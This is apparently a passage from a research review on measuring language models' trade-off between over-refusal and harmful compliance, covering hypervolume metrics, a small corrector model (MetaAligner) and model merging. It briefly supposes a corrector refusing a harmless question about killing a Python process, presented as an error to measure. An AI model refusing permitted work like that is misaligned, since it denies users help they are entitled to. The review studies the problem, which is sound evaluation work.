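Researchers commonly use hypervolume, the area that a set of points dominates, to summarize a frontier as a single number. The evaluator first picks a reference point with high rates of both errors. The area then includes every operating point that is no worse than the reference point on either rate and that some model in the set matches or beats on both.

With the reference point at 50% over-refusal and 50% harmful compliance, the hypothetical labeler at 20% on both rates dominates a square of 30 by 30, or 900 square points. If an evaluator also plots the labeler at a higher threshold (10% and 34.4%) and a lower one (34.4% and 10%), each new point adds a strip of 10 by 15.6, or 156 square points. The total rises to 1,212, although the labeler is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A very fine sweep of the same labeler's thresholds would reach about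 1,470.

The improved and shifted student, at 4% over-refusal and 20% harmful compliance, has a much better frontier. Its single point dominates an area of 46 by 30 percentage points, or 1,380 square points, which is more than the labeler's three points dominate but less than the labeler's full sweep does. The comparison is fair only if both models are swept in the same way. Gupta and colleagues plotted every method at the same eleven weightings, whereas Liu searched far more settings for extrapolation than for simple averaging, which could enlarge extrapolation's dominated area even if the method were no better.

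The reference point matters too. If it were set at 30% for both error rates, the labeler's two extra thresholds would add nothing, because each has one error rate above 30%. Comparing the models at the same rate of harmful compliance avoids having to choose a reference point.

### A small model that corrects a large one

In *MetaAligner*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, the "weak" in "weak-to-strong" describes an answer, not a labeler. A small model receives a question, another model's answer and a list of goals such as "harmless" and "helpful", then rewrites the answer to serve those goals better. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with the less preferred one as input and the preferred one as the target.

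The smallest corrector, with 1.1 billion parameters, raised the win rates of Llama 2 70B, a model more than 60 times its size, by an average of 12 to 13 points on three datasets. GPT-4 judged the rewritten answers against the datasets' reference answers. GPT-4 had also supplied the training preferences for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so part of that gain may be specific to GPT-4's judgments.

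The large model's parameters never change, so it can't learn anything from the small model that corrects its answers, but users still see the small model's mistakes. If the small model reacts to the word "kill", it may replace a good answer about killing a Python process with a refusal. To measure its effect on the safety trade-off, an evaluator would compare over-refusal and harmful compliance before and after correction. The result would describe the two models working together, not a student that has learned from a labeler.

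Liu mentions weak-to-strong generalization in another sense, asking as a question for future work whether merging weights chosen for a small model would also suit a larger one. This would transfer a setting between models rather than a set of judgments.

### Using these methods on a labeler and a student

Merging models could help evaluate chatbots that have no usable refusal score. An evaluator could train two students on the same weak labeler's judgments, one on its helpfulness preferences and one on its harmlessness preferences, then merge them in several proportions. Each merged student would give one operating point. Merging two copies of the labeler in the same way, one trained on gold preferences for each goal, would show what the weaker model can achieve.

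The combined requests from Huang and colleagues would also make good test items. A labeler that can only mark a whole request "refuse" or "answer" has no correct label for the bicycle question. If a student trained on such labels still helped fix the bicycle but declined to help open the lock, it would be doing something its labels couldn't represent.

Most importantly, the published frontiers lack a curve for the labeler. Li and colleagues plot the models that learned from their two reward models, but not the reward models' own decisions. Without that curve, readers can't tell whether a trained model reached a better trade-off than its reward models could, or only a different point on the trade-off they already offered.

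An evaluator could use the two reward models to choose between a written refusal and a written answer for each test prompt. Repeating this with different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness would trace the reward models' own trade-off frontier. The evaluator could then compare that frontier with the trained model's, using independent gold labels.
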